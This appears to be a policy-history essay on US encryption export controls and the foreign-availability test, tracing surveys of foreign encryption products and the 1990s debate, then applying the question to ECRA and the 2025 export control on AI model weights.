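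The board needed the Commerce Secretary's agreement, but a company could have challenged his refusal in court. The President could have overridden the board on national security grounds, and no court could have reviewed his decision.

Senator John Ashcroft supported the PROTECT Act but told the Senate Commerce Committee that the board would be too slow, because it could take 60 days to establish what anyone could find out in a few moments on the internet. He preferred his 1998 E-PRIVACY bill, which included a license exception when comparable foreign products were available and allowed 15 days for review. The committee approved the PROTECT Act without amendment on June 23, 1999, but the bill went no further either.

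The Clinton administration opposed both 1999 bills, but that September it announced that companies could export encryption of any key length to nongovernment buyers after a technical review, except in seven countries it considered sponsors of terrorism. The new rules took effect in January 2000. They gave companies much of the access the bills had promised, but Commerce still had no duty to lift the remaining controls when a foreign company sold the same product.

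## What did the surveys of foreign encryption products find?

Between 1993 and 1999, American researchers repeatedly counted the encryption products made outside the United States, and the total rose from 264 to 805. The foreign availability rules did not cover encryption, so no official had to act on these counts, but members of Congress quoted them. Cantwell's figure of more than 200 foreign products presumably came from the first survey.

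### The first survey

Stephen Walker presented that survey to a House subcommittee on October 12, 1993 (Walker 1993). He ran Trusted Information Systems (TIS), a computer security company, after 22 years in the Defense Department, including work at the NSA. He also spoke for the Software Publishers Association, the main trade association of the personal computer software industry. By his account, the administration had argued that American companies lost no sales to export controls because there were no competing foreign products. It said free copies of DES on the internet did not count because they were not commercial products. The association commissioned the survey in May 1993 to test the administration's claim about foreign competition.

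The team concentrated on products that encrypted text, files or data communications with DES or an equivalent, since American companies could rarely export those. It left out products for fax and voice. By October it had found 264 foreign products from 21 countries, and almost a third of them were British. DES was used in 123 of the foreign products. The team had confirmed that 58 DES products were pure software, either programs that a user installed from a floppy disk or kits for building encryption into other programs. Most foreign encryption products still came as hardware or as hardware combined with software.

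The team gathered names from product literature, reference guides, the trade press, association members and requests posted on the internet. At least two people read each product's literature independently, and the team telephoned vendors when technical details were unclear.

It also bought some of the products. DES programs from Denmark, Germany, Israel and the United Kingdom arrived within days, as did a Russian program that used a Soviet-designed equivalent of DES. Walker called them all first-rate.

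These purchases were stronger evidence than catalogue entries, because they showed that the programs existed and that the sellers would ship them. But every shipment went to a buyer in the United States, and the German programs came from distributors in Virginia and Connecticut. Under Part 768, the test is whether the country targeted by the control can get the product. Walker believed that the same companies could ship to most of the non-Communist world with little delay, but he called this a conjecture. A distributor in Bahrain refused his team's order for a British program because the United States was outside its sales area.

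### How the count grew

TIS continued the survey until December 1997. Lance Hoffman, a computer scientist at George Washington University who had worked on the survey with TIS, reported the results of an October 1994 update in *Encryption Policy for the Global Information Infrastructure* (1995). Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues reported the 1997 total in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (1999) and then updated it themselves.

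| Date | Foreign products | Countries | US products | Ciphers in the foreign products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1993 | 264 | 21 | 288 | 123 used DES |
| October 1994 | 394 | 24, including the US | 476 | About half used DES |
| December 1997 | 656 | 29 | 963 | No figure given |
| June 1999 | 805 | 35 | Not recounted | At least 167 used something stronger than DES |

The 1999 team looked for ciphers stronger than DES, the US government's published standard, because a $250,000 machine had recently found a DES key. Of the 167 foreign products with stronger ciphers, at least 123, or about three-quarters, offered Triple DES, which applies that standard several times with different keys. At least 54 offered IDEA, a Swiss cipher with a 128-bit key, and some offered both.

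The table exaggerates how fast foreign supply grew. The 1993 team left out fax and voice products, but the later database had categories for both. The researchers also had longer to look, and they kept finding products that earlier searches might have missed. The 1999 team reported 149 new products, which is the difference between 656 and 805, so it seems to have removed nothing from the 1997 list, although some of those products had probably left the market by then.

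Some companies also had several products on the list. Mexico's total rose from one to six because the team found one firm with five products. Between 1997 and 1999 the number of products rose by 23 percent, while the number of foreign companies, including distributors, rose by only 8 percent, from 474 to 512.

The number of American products grew faster than the number of foreign ones while the researchers counted both. The foreign share of the total fell from 48 percent in 1993 to 41 percent in 1997. If the controls were driving the development of encryption abroad, they had not yet stopped American companies from releasing new products at home. Many of those companies could not export their products, however. In 1993, 142 of the 288 American products used DES, which generally made them ineligible for export.

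### What a count can show

The surveys disproved the claim that there were no foreign encryption products. The first few dozen products were enough to do so, and finding another 500 added little to the case because software is so easy to copy.

The larger totals suggested a flourishing foreign industry but did not measure how widely its products were used. The database recorded each product's name and version, its maker and country, the computers it ran on, what it encrypted, which ciphers it used and how the company distributed it, but not its sales. The 1999 team's questionnaire had an optional space for the number of units sold, but the team found most of its new products by searching the web. A program with a dozen users therefore counted the same as the firewall made by Check Point, an Israeli company that reported more than 77,000 installations.

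Hoffman and colleagues tried to fill this gap with short profiles of nine foreign competitors, including Check Point, which had 23 percent of the world firewall market in 1997. Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, was the clearest case of lost American business. The browsers that Netscape and Microsoft exported had only weak encryption, so Brokat sold German banks stronger encryption. By 1998 it had half of the European internet banking market and had started selling other software for electronic commerce.

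The Brokat case came from the findings of a subcommittee that advised the Commerce Department, which Hoffman and colleagues printed as an appendix. The subcommittee believed the controls were hurting American industry but warned that counting foreign products did not accurately measure the damage. A customer might prefer a local supplier whatever the American rules were, or might not buy encryption at all until a serious loss made it seem necessary.

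An official had raised a similar objection in July 1993, telling a government advisory board that the survey needed to assess the foreign products' effect on the market. Walker replied that Commerce never asked for market share in similar cases, only for proof that foreign products existed. He was right about market share, but the EAA also required comparable quality and sufficient quantity.

The count also didn't cover who used the products. The *New York Times* article in the Senate Commerce Committee's hearing record noted that the 1999 report offered no evidence of use abroad. The customers in the nine sketches were mainly banks, manufacturers, telephone companies and friendly governments. Their purchases show that American companies had real rivals, but they are little evidence of whether terrorists or hostile armies had begun to encrypt their messages. Hoffman's best evidence on that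 point was that strong encryption took almost no effort to get. He told the newspaper that a magazine from a French newsstand had come with a disc of free encryption programs, some stronger than DES.

A count of foreign products also could not show what would have happened without the controls. At the hearing, Senator Bill Frist asked Hoffman whether they had been effective in controlling the development of encryption overseas. Hoffman answered that they had been "marginally effective" and that the market had mattered more.

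In some cases the controls gave foreign companies a selling point. Cybernetica, an Estonian company, advertised long keys, no back doors and no export restrictions. Baltimore Technologies, a British and Irish company, sold WebSecure to people whose American browsers were limited to 40-bit keys. WebSecure routed their web traffic through its own program, which encrypted the data with a 128-bit key, so customers could keep their browsers. A foreign company could therefore weaken the control without making a browser of its own.

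### Who paid, and were the foreign products as good?

Opponents of the controls paid for the surveys. The Software Publishers Association commissioned the first one, and Americans for Computer Privacy, the lobbying group that Heiman represented, helped pay for the 1999 update. Hoffman's partner on the update was NAI Labs, formerly the research division of TIS and by then part of another security company, Network Associates. TIS had its own interest in the first survey because it sold encrypted email software that it could not export even to the British Ministry of Defence. Hoffman's curriculum vitae from 2000 shows that he had also advised the publishers' association on its lobbying to reverse the government's policy.

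The sponsorship is a weak reason to doubt the counts, because the researchers published lists of the products and companies, and officials could check them by calling the suppliers. It matters more for the team's judgments of quality, which outsiders could not check in the same way.

Hoffman and colleagues concluded that foreign and American products were comparable in quality on average, and that both groups included good and bad ones. They based this on their experience with foreign products. NAI Labs had bought a number of them through ordinary channels over the life of the survey and had downloaded many more. But the team published no test results, did not state how many products it had examined, and described no method for comparing them. It had three weeks for the whole update and warned that it could not guarantee the accuracy of its product list.

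The name of a cipher is a poor guide to a product's security. Suppose a program uses Triple DES with a 168-bit key but derives the key from the computer's clock. An eavesdropper who knows roughly when a message was sent might have only a few million keys to try, which an ordinary computer could do quickly. The database would still list the program among the 167 strong products. In a 1996 study, the Commerce Department and the NSA had suggested that some foreign products might be less secure than their labels indicated.

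American products could have the same flaws, and Hoffman and colleagues said they had seen poor American and foreign ones. Their finding is plausible because the main ciphers were public and many countries had competent programmers. Ten of the 15 designs that the US government was then considering to replace DES came from abroad. This is evidence of foreign expertise, but a formal claim under Part 768 would have required comparing particular products.

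The surveys helped change at least one senator's mind. Kerry had hoped American policy could slow the spread of encryption, but he told the June 1999 hearing that the growth of strong products abroad made this harder to believe. He read the new figures aloud and supported the PROTECT Act. The Clinton administration relaxed its rules three months later, and George Washington University's *Survey of World Wide Availability of Cryptographic Products* describes the 1999 report as "arguably leading to changes" in the controls.

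### The 2016 survey

Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016) repeated the survey 17 years later in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*. Bruce Schneier wrote the book whose source code Karn had tried to export. By 2016 the American dispute was about whether companies should have to build in a way for police to decrypt customers' data, which critics call a backdoor. The FBI complained that it could no longer read some suspects' messages and files, and it wanted companies such as Apple to be able to unlock phones on demand.

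A backdoor law weakens a product for everyone, including Americans, rather than withholding it from foreigners as an export control does. But both policies depend on their targets being unable to get a substitute elsewhere. A backdoor in American phones and apps helps the police only if the suspect uses those phones and apps. Schneier and colleagues wanted to find out how easily a suspect could switch to a product not subject to American law.

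Schneier's team found 865 products from 55 countries, 546 of them from outside the United States. Germany had the most foreign products, with 112, followed by the United Kingdom, Canada, France and Sweden. Forty-four percent of the foreign products were free and 34 percent were open source, meaning anyone could read the code and usually adapt it. Schneier collected about 600 entries by asking the readers of his blog and newsletter, and the team found the rest in app stores, on Wikipedia and on websites where programmers share code.

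The 2016 total of 546 is lower than the 1999 total of 805, but this does not mean that supply had shrunk. Neither team claimed to have found everything, and very few of the 1999 products reappeared in 2016. By then a buyer could download almost any product immediately, while many of the earlier ones had been available only by mail. The 2016 totals were also approximate. The paper counts 587 organizations that sold or gave away encryption, but Schneier (2016) gives 619 in the announcement, *Worldwide Encryption Products Survey*.

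Schneier and colleagues also concluded that foreign products were as good as American ones. Their direct evidence was weaker than the 1999 team's because they relied on marketing materials. They added that foreigners had designed the US government's two most recent encryption standards, and that American products regularly had security flaws too.

*A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* also described how easily a product could change countries, which the earlier surveys had not discussed. In 2014 Silent Circle moved its headquarters from the United States to Switzerland. That year the anonymous developers of TrueCrypt, a free program for encrypting disks, abandoned it. Because the code was public, other programmers continued it in separate versions from France, Germany and Tanzania. If a government had shut down one of these projects, the other two would still have been available.

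Schneier and colleagues described the 1999 survey as proof that export controls had done nothing to reduce the availability of encryption around the world. That claim is stronger than Hoffman's own answer to the Senate. The survey could not have proved it without some way of knowing what foreigners would have used without the controls.

Schneier and colleagues' argument about backdoors depends less on the numbers, because a criminal can avoid an American backdoor by using just one good foreign program. They accepted that some criminals would be too careless or lazy to switch, and that American products were still the most widely used. They expected a backdoor law to catch those criminals but miss the smarter ones it was meant for, while exposing millions of ordinary users who had no reason to switch.

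## How did the government answer the claim that encryption controls were futile?

By 1996 officials no longer denied that foreign companies sold encryption. They argued instead that some of the foreign products were weaker than advertised, that few people used them, and that the countries producing them had export controls of their own.

### Were the foreign products as good as their labels?

The government's evidence on quality came mainly from a study by the Commerce Department and the NSA. In July 1994, Gore had promised Cantwell studies of the controls. The National Security Advisor ordered this one late that year, according to *PRD/NSC 48*, a page on the Federation of American Scientists' website. Commerce's BXA examined the market, while the NSA examined foreign products and laws. They finished in July 1995, and Commerce published a declassified version on January 11, 1996.

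Banisar (1996) circulated the executive summary for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group that was suing for the full text. BXA had found that 75 percent of the general-purpose software on foreign markets, such as word processors and databases, was American. So were all the general-purpose programs it found with encryption features. Foreign companies competed mainly in security-specific software, whose main purpose is protection. British, German and Israeli makers sold such programs abroad, and local suppliers had an advantage because they could work closely with their customers.

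To test quality, the NSA obtained 28 foreign programs from 22 producers in 10 countries. Twenty-one supposedly used DES, and the other seven used their makers' own ciphers. Commerce announced that some of the 28 were less secure than advertised, but the government blacked out the results, so the public could not learn how many fell short or how badly. The published summary also did not compare the 28 with American programs, so it could not show whether their quality was comparable.

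The Bureau of Export Administration drew bolder conclusions in *Encryption*, a chapter of its 1999 report on foreign policy controls. The chapter described American encryption as superior "on the whole" and cited the 1995 study as finding that claims of widespread foreign availability were inaccurate. But in that study, the NSA had confirmed that a significant number of foreign security programs existed.

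For its 1996 report, the National Research Council examined brochures and manuals that TIS had collected and found several products that handled keys badly, regardless of how strong their ciphers were. One British program did not distinguish between upper and lower case and accepted a key of a single character, though its manual recommended at least six. Six letters and digits give about 2.2 billion combinations, roughly one five-hundredth of the number possible with the 40-bit keys that American companies could already export. The committee expected that testing the products themselves would reveal more flaws, since companies do not describe flaws in their brochures.

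The committee had no reason to believe that American stand-alone products were any better on average than foreign ones. It also cited a magazine review of eight popular American programs with built-in encryption. The reviewer, who was not skilled in cryptography, got into the protected files of four of them in less than two hours. Flaws found in both foreign and American products would not have disproved the claim that the two were comparable in quality.

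The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, published a reply to the official view, *The Myth of Superiority of American Encryption Products* (Wolfe, 1998). Henry Wolfe, who taught computer security in New Zealand, complained that the blacked-out analysis was difficult to rebut. He argued that no country had an advantage in mathematics that anyone could learn. He pointed to the Swiss cipher IDEA and to GOST, a Russian cipher with a 256-bit key. He also described two New Zealand systems for public-key encryption, which lets people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. His examples of finished products included F-Secure Desktop, a Finnish program on sale in more than 50 countries.

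Wolfe had a good answer to doubts that foreigners could design strong ciphers, but the NSA had tested finished programs, and a programmer can ruin a strong cipher by using it badly. Wolfe reported no security tests of the Finnish program or any other. The government would not publish its test results, and its critics had published no tests of their own, so outsiders could not settle how good the programs were.

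### Could weak products still take sales?

Even if the NSA was right about the foreign products, American companies could lose sales to them. Commerce and the NSA conceded in their study that products labeled as strong could hurt American competitiveness "even if they are less secure than claimed". William Reinsch, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told the Senate in *New Directions in Commercial Encryption Policy* (1996) that foreign products advertising strong encryption had already damaged American competitiveness, whether or not the advertising was accurate. The Bureau of Export Administration explained in 1999 that few if any customers checked the quality of a product's encryption before they bought it.

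But a lost sale did not always mean that the buyer had found an equivalent product. Suppose a foreign company rejects an American program with a 40-bit key and buys a local one that is labeled DES but has a flaw the NSA can exploit. The NSA can still read the company's messages, so from its point of view the control has worked. The control would not work against a buyer with enough expertise to avoid the flawed products, and officials never claimed that all 28 were flawed.

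Officials also doubted that the losses were large. BXA sent a questionnaire to 206 software companies and other interested parties, and 36 makers of encryption software completed it. Most could not or would not estimate the cost of the controls. Only one gave specific examples of a foreign competitor winning a sale after the government had refused an American company a license. The State Department had refused a license to only two of the respondents.

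These low numbers are weak evidence that the controls cost little, because many companies avoided applying for licenses. Banisar's copy of the summary describes small security companies that sold only in the United States and larger ones that weakened their encryption or made two versions. Companies told the National Research Council that they had held products back after officials informally warned them to expect a refusal. A foreign customer who expects a refusal may never contact an American company, so nobody records a lost sale. Sources in 14 of the 31 countries BXA surveyed believed the controls limited American market share, while sources in seven saw little or no effect.

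The National Research Council could not estimate the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100, but it considered a few hundred million dollars a year a plausible minimum. It did hear of specific losses. In one, the State Department delayed an American bank's export of encryption to a branch in China because of China's human rights record, and a Swiss firm won the contract.

### Keeping strong encryption out of ordinary software

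The government wanted to stop strong encryption from becoming a standard feature of software that people bought for other reasons. Users of a separate encryption program had to find it, install it and persuade correspondents to use a compatible one, so hundreds of specialized foreign products could exist without much effect on what most people used. This argument about adoption did not depend on secret tests.

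The National Research Council accepted much of this, concluding that the controls had had a "nontrivial impact in retarding the use of cryptography worldwide". American companies made more than half of the world's information technology sales, and foreign vendors had not yet filled the gap that the controls created. Very few of them offered general software with encryption built in. Free programs on the internet had not filled the gap either, because large companies wanted products that a reputable supplier would support.

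The investigation of Philip Zimmermann was an example of this concern about numbers. Zimmermann wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email, which someone else posted on the internet. The Justice Department investigated him for possible export violations and closed the case in January 1996 without filing charges. The National Research Council reasoned that two copies of a good program abroad posed no plausible threat to national security, but that 20 million might. The export rules set no threshold for the number of users, so the government could prevent the 20 million only by treating the first copy as a violation.

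The controls also affected what Americans used. Microsoft planned to ship a version of its Windows NT operating system worldwide with a 40-bit encryption module. Americans could replace the module with a stronger one, but the committee expected many would not. Netscape sold Americans a boxed browser with 128-bit encryption, but far more used the 40-bit version, which they could download. Commerce and the NSA had found little evidence that the controls reduced the choice of products at home, though they acknowledged that some mass-market programs might have weaker encryption as a result. The committee concluded that the controls had weakened many of the general-purpose products Americans bought.

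Foreign programmers sometimes added strong encryption to American software. In March 1998 Netscape published its browser's source code without the encryption routines, so the export controls did not apply. Wolfe described how nine Australian and three British developers formed a group to put full-strength encryption back in. A version called Cryptozilla was ready 15 hours after the release. Wolfe considered this an excellent example of the controls' failure. The episode showed that foreigners could quickly strengthen a popular American product, but Wolfe gave no figures on how many people used the result.

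A stronger browser also made little difference on websites that did not offer encryption. *Encryption Policy and Market Trends* (Denning, 1997) cited a survey published in December 1996, which found that only 10 percent of about 650,000 public websites offered encrypted connections.

But low use abroad did not prove that the controls were working. The National Research Council pointed out that few people used encryption even in the United States, where they could legally buy any strength they wanted. Denning cited an estimate, based on a survey of American business users, that 17 percent of companies used encryption for confidentiality in 1995. People abroad might have had just as little interest in encryption without the controls. The Council's committee thought that lack of interest and the controls had probably both played a part. If lack of interest mattered more, the controls would seem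 to work only until people began to worry about security.

### Was delay worth the cost?

The National Research Council concluded that the controls had helped delay both the spread of strong encryption and the development of common standards that would have sped it up. The delay gave the NSA more time to read foreign messages, but not those of governments with their own excellent ciphers.

The harm from delay could also outlast the controls, because a company already using foreign software might not pay to switch to a better American product later. The NSA would then lose the product information that American exporters had to give officials, and foreign makers would have no reason to supply similar information.

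Officials and companies disagreed partly because they had different time frames in mind. The committee observed that officials considered the foreign products on sale when they made a licensing decision, while companies worried about what a rival might sell next. Reinsch accepted in 1996 that foreign firms would eventually supply strong encryption if American companies could not meet the growing demand for it. The administration planned to make key recovery common before that happened.

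Barbara McNamara, the NSA's deputy director, defended the controls at the Senate Commerce Committee's June 1999 hearing on the PROTECT Act. She said foreign products were often less widely used than reported, less secure than advertised and harder to use. Many of the world's communications were still unencrypted, and she warned that freeing exports would encourage more of the NSA's targets to encrypt theirs.

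Senator Ashcroft asked about a terrorist group that bought encryption from Siemens in Germany and used it to exchange messages with people in the United States. Reinsch agreed that this would not violate American export law and said the policy had never aimed to prevent it. Ashcroft replied that officials kept citing this very threat to justify the controls. McNamara answered that the government could find a way to deal with one terrorist. She was concerned about "the ubiquitous use of encryption around the world", and she offered to explain more in a classified briefing.

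McNamara's answer fits the NSA's interest in reading communications on a large scale. It is less convincing as a defense of controls meant to stop terrorists, who need only one good program. Yet BXA's annual reports cited the use of encryption by terrorists and drug smugglers as a reason for the controls. Reinsch tried to reconcile the two aims by arguing that if products that helped law enforcement became the market standard, some terrorists would use them too. He did not expect this in every case, and he gave no estimate of how often it would happen.

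Reinsch also conceded that if 128-bit encryption was not yet widely available, it soon would be. Ashcroft expected it to become ubiquitous whatever the United States did, and warned that if American companies could not supply it, people would use foreign software.

Reinsch also objected more broadly that if foreign availability were the only criterion, the United States would have no controls on machine tools, biological toxins or the ingredients of chemical weapons, because it no longer had a monopoly on them. This objection was weaker against the EAA's test, which also considered other countries' export controls, so his comparison of encryption with these goods depended on whether other countries restricted encryption too.

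### Did other countries restrict encryption?

Commerce and the NSA found in their study that all the countries that were major producers of commercial encryption controlled its export to some extent, some more strictly than others. According to Banisar's copy of the summary, some governments said they generally limited DES exports to financial uses, yet American officials had in some cases bought DES products from those countries for other purposes. Those governments may have been more lenient because the buyer was in the United States.

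The National Research Council concluded that foreign controls tended to be less strict than American ones. It was harder, for example, to export encryption from the United States to Britain than the other way around. The council added that a competitor could emerge from just one country with weak controls, because a software company needs relatively little capital.

American officials tried to close such gaps through the Wassenaar Arrangement, the 1996 successor to COCOM, under which 33 countries coordinated their export controls on arms and dual-use goods. An exemption written in 1991, the General Software Note, let members export mass-market software without restriction. At that time, the main users of encryption were banks, governments and armies. By the late 1990s the exemption covered ordinary programs with encryption of any strength, so other members could freely export the products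 that worried the NSA most.

In December 1998 the members agreed to change the rules. David Aaron, President Clinton's special envoy on encryption, led the American effort. Testimony in the Senate Commerce Committee's record and the Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000) describe the main changes.

| | Before the agreement | After the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption with keys of up to 56 bits | On the control list | Free of control |
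| Mass-market software | Exempt at any key length | Exempt only up to 64 bits |
| Mass-market hardware | No exemption | Exempt up to 64 bits |
| Certain consumer goods, such as DVD products and home cordless phones | On the control list | Free of control at any key length |
| Reporting of encryption exports | Required | Not required |

The agreement therefore loosened controls on weak encryption and tightened them on strong mass-market software. It did not oblige any member to refuse an export, so two governments could comply with it and still make opposite decisions about the same program. Reinsch told the Senate that governments could now review exports of products above 64 bits under their own procedures, and that most members allowed such exports.

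McNamara said that the other 32 members held encryption products to the same or similar standards as the United States did. In its 1999 chapter, the Bureau of Export Administration was more cautious, acknowledging that members' licensing practices varied, such as in how they treated mass-market software and internet downloads. These exceptions mattered because ordinary users were likely to get strong encryption in those ways. Wolfe, writing a few weeks before the agreement, considered Finland to have no controls in effect and said that New Zealand's controls had not stopped one of the country's public-key systems from being licensed around the world.

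At least three producing countries were also outside the Wassenaar Arrangement. The 1999 survey found encryption products in 35 foreign countries, but the arrangement had only 32 members besides the United States. An agreement on future exports could not affect the free programs that people had already downloaded.

### How did the official view change?

The EAA required the Commerce Department to explain why it expected its foreign policy controls to work. In its report for 2000, the Bureau of Export Administration wrote that few countries could produce highly sophisticated encryption. Because those countries generally shared American security concerns, it concluded that the controls could be very effective.

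A year later, the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* described the number of capable countries as growing, which is compatible with the earlier statement that it was small. BXA still concluded that the controls could be very effective, because the growth was mostly in friendly countries and a core group of companies supplied much of the world's encryption. Its argument now relied less on a shortage of capable countries and more on the cooperation of friendly ones.

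That cooperation could also loosen controls. After the European Union adopted new rules, the United States relaxed its own again in October 2000 to coordinate with them. American companies could then export most encryption to any buyer in the 15 EU countries and eight others as soon as they notified BXA.

BXA also acknowledged that some of the remaining controls were hard to enforce. It found open-source encryption harder to control than companies' proprietary products. One company, BMC Engineering, told BXA that controls on internet sales were unenforceable because sellers could not verify who the buyers were.

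Foreign supply was part of the official case for relaxing the controls in January 2000, but officials did not say that it had made them futile. The Bureau of Export Administration described the new policy as a response to "international marketplace developments" and said it would help American industry keep its technological lead. In the same passage, it repeated Clinton's finding that exports could do harm even when comparable foreign products were available. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* also describes political pressure at home from industry and privacy groups, which had been lobbying Congress to loosen the controls.

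## What does US law say about foreign availability when the item is an AI model?

US law no longer requires officials to lift an export control when foreigners can get an equivalent item elsewhere. In 2018 Congress repealed most of the Export Administration Act and replaced it with the Export Control Reform Act, under which officials sometimes have to consider foreign supply but can keep the control anyway. A Commerce Department regulation of January 2025 automatically exempted a closed AI model once someone published the weights of a more advanced one, but Commerce abandoned the regulation before companies had to comply.

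### What replaced the EAA

ECRA's policy statement, in section 4811 of the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* (2021), describes unilateral controls on items "widely available from foreign sources" as generally "less effective" in keeping buyers from acquiring them. Under this policy, officials should limit unilateral controls to protecting specific national security and foreign policy interests. This limit is much weaker than the EAA's ban on ineffective controls, because officials can nearly always name an interest that a control protects.

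Congress tried to give the policy statement some force by allowing officials to use their ECRA powers only to further all of the statement's ten policies. But those policies include both preserving American military superiority and keeping American companies competitive abroad, and a control on a frontier model could help with the first while hurting the second.

Section 4813 is firmer, requiring the Commerce Secretary to establish a process for assessing whether a foreign item is comparable in quality to a controlled one and available in large enough quantities to make the control ineffective. The process must include "a mechanism to address that disparity", but Congress did not define the mechanism. Ending the license requirement would address the disparity, and persuading the foreign supplier's government to adopt the same control might too.

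Congress also left out the parts of the EAA that had forced officials to make a decision. ECRA sets no deadline for an assessment and does not end a license requirement if officials take too long. It also has no national security override, because a finding of foreign availability no longer obliges anyone to lift a control.

### The factors for emerging technologies

Section 4817 is the part of ECRA most likely to apply to a new kind of AI model. It requires the President to run a process, involving several departments, that identifies "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security and not already covered by certain other controls. The process must take three things into account:

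1. the development of these technologies in foreign countries
2. the effect that export controls may have on their development in the United States
3. the effectiveness of the controls in limiting their spread to foreign countries.

The wording was the same in the U.S. Code as of April 2026. The first factor is broader than foreign availability, since a foreign research program could count before it had produced anything to sell. The third factor is closest to the EAA's test. If a Chinese company published a model as good as the best American one, officials would have to consider whether restricting the American model could still keep the capability from spreading.

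In the law review note *AI Export Controls*, Cremean (2025) treats the factors as a three-part test. She argues that many controls on AI software would be ineffective and that this is why agencies have imposed so few. Congress, however, did not set a threshold for passing such a test. Officials must consider the factors but can decide how much each one matters. They could study a foreign model, conclude that it was just as good as the American one, and still comply with this requirement if they restricted the American one.

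Once the process has identified a technology, the Secretary has even less discretion to act on foreign availability. With some exceptions, he must require a license for exports to any country under a US embargo, including an arms embargo. China is under a US arms embargo, so he would have to require a license for exports there even if Chinese companies already had the technology.

Congress also made unilateral controls easier to keep than they were in the 1980s, when they expired unless the government could justify renewing them. Under section 4817, the Secretary of State must propose the control to the international export control groups so that other countries adopt it too. If a group has not adopted it after three years, the agency in charge may consider whether national security still justifies acting alone, but the control does not expire in the meantime.

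A company could not easily enforce the factors in court. Section 4821 exempts nearly all decisions under ECRA from the main provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that companies normally use to challenge regulators. Constitutional claims like Karn's may survive, and courts sometimes hear claims that an official had no legal power to act, but neither would much help a company that thinks officials gave too little weight to a foreign rival. Enforcement is therefore mostly up to Congress, which receives an annual report on what the controls have achieved and how they have affected American technological leadership.

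Section 4817(b)(1) also allows interim controls, which the Secretary can impose just by informing a company that it needs a license. The three factors still formally apply, because the Secretary may use these controls only for technology already identified through the process, which must consider the factors and invite public comment. But outsiders might never learn whether officials had followed that process, because the notice can go to a single company and ECRA keeps most licensing information confidential.

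Officials can also avoid section 4817 entirely. The law firm Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* points out that BIS has always had authority to impose unilateral controls for national security and foreign policy reasons. Under section 4813, BIS can also tell individual companies that they need a license, and officials don't have to consider the three factors first.

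### Could an AI developer file a claim under Part 768?

The old claims procedure, Part 768, was still in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, on June 11, 2026, although it still cites the EAA as its authority. Section 4826 of ECRA keeps regulations issued under the EAA in effect until officials change or revoke them.

Part 768 is dated. It lists six current NATO members, including Estonia and Romania, as "controlled countries", and it directs some findings to "the former COCOM regime" for review. Yet the Bureau of Industry and Security still invites claims. Its *Foreign Availability Assessments Q&A Guidance* suggests the procedure to exporters who are losing out to suppliers in countries outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, and mentions an assessment concerning China from 2014 and 2015.

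Suppose Commerce added an American model's weights to its control list for national security reasons. The developer argues that the license requirement for China is pointless because a Chinese company has published an equivalent model. Part 768's exclusion for encryption would not apply, so the developer could file a claim, and two of the four criteria would be fairly easy to meet:

- **Available in fact:** an item counts as available to a country that produces it, so the developer would not have to prove that anyone had shipped the model to China.
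- **Non-US source:** the Chinese company is outside US jurisdiction, though BIS would also want to know how far its model depended on American technology.
- **Sufficient quantity:** the Chinese army can copy the weights as often as it likes, but officials might reply that it lacks the computing hardware to run enough copies.
- **Comparable quality:** the Chinese model would have to match the American one in function, technological approach and performance, and also have the characteristics in the control list entry.

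That last requirement could defeat the claim even if the models performed equally well. If the list entry covered models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, a Chinese model trained more efficiently might fall below that threshold. It would then lack a listed characteristic, although a buyer would probably not care how much computation its training used.

The developer's claim might not qualify under Part 768, which covers items only to the extent that Commerce controls them for national security purposes. BIS calls these "national security (NS) controlled items", using the label from its control list. Commerce could control a model under a different label. In 2025, it put the license requirement for model weights in section 742.6 of its regulations, which deals with regional stability. A developer could have argued that BIS justified the control partly on national security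 grounds, but BIS would probably have treated the claim as outside Part 768.

A restriction on one company's named models, like the order to Anthropic in June 2026, may not depend on a list entry, in which case BIS would have no listed characteristics to compare. If the restriction covered prompts and replies rather than weights, officials could also argue that Part 768 did not apply, because that part covers only commodities, software and technology.

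These gaps make it doubtful that Part 768 is the process Congress ordered in section 4813. That instruction covers any item controlled under ECRA, whatever the reason for the control. Commerce may have to create a broader procedure, but a company would struggle to find a court that could order Commerce to do so.

Even with a strong claim, the developer could be left waiting until both models were obsolete. Part 768 still sets deadlines, but a license requirement no longer ends when Commerce misses one, because Congress repealed that rule with the rest of the EAA. BIS could also abolish the procedure without inviting public comment, as long as the President notified two congressional committees first.

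### The 2025 control on weights

The AI diffusion rule dealt with the same problem without a claims procedure. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the rule, formally the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Most of it concerned advanced chips, but it also added entry 4E091 to the Commerce Control List, for the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models".

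The entry covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ computational operations. Developers needed a license to send these models' weights abroad, though the rule exempted companies from a list of favored countries if they stored the weights securely. BIS did not control weights that a developer had published.

BIS then added a second threshold. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, entry 4E091 did not cover any model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published model. As open-weight models grew, this threshold would "float upwards" and more closed models would fall below it.

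Suppose an American company trained two closed models, one with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and the other with 6 × 10²⁶. The most advanced open-weight model took only 4 × 10²⁵, so the fixed line applies and both closed models need a license.

A Chinese company then publishes a model that took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train and is now the most advanced open-weight model. This raises the threshold above the smaller American model, which leaves the control list that day. Its developer can now store the weights in a foreign data center without a license under 4E091. The larger American model stays controlled until someone publishes a model that took more than 6 × 10²⁶ operations.

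The 3 × 10²⁶ model would have raised the threshold by the same amount even if an American company had released it. In this respect the exemption resembled Cantwell's 1993 bill, which would have freed generally available encryption software, wherever it came from. If anyone in the world can download a set of weights, it matters little to a foreign buyer that an American company posted them.

| | EAA procedure | 4E091 exemption |
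|---|---|---|
| What starts it | A claim, a committee's certification or the Secretary's own decision | Publication of a more advanced model |
| Basis of comparison | Function, performance and other key characteristics | Number of training operations |
| Source of the rival item | Outside US jurisdiction | Anywhere |
| Who applies the test | The Commerce Secretary | The developer, who can ask BIS to confirm the result |
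| Time taken | Four months, after screening | None |
| Presidential override | Up to 18 months, with negotiations | None, though BIS could amend the rule |

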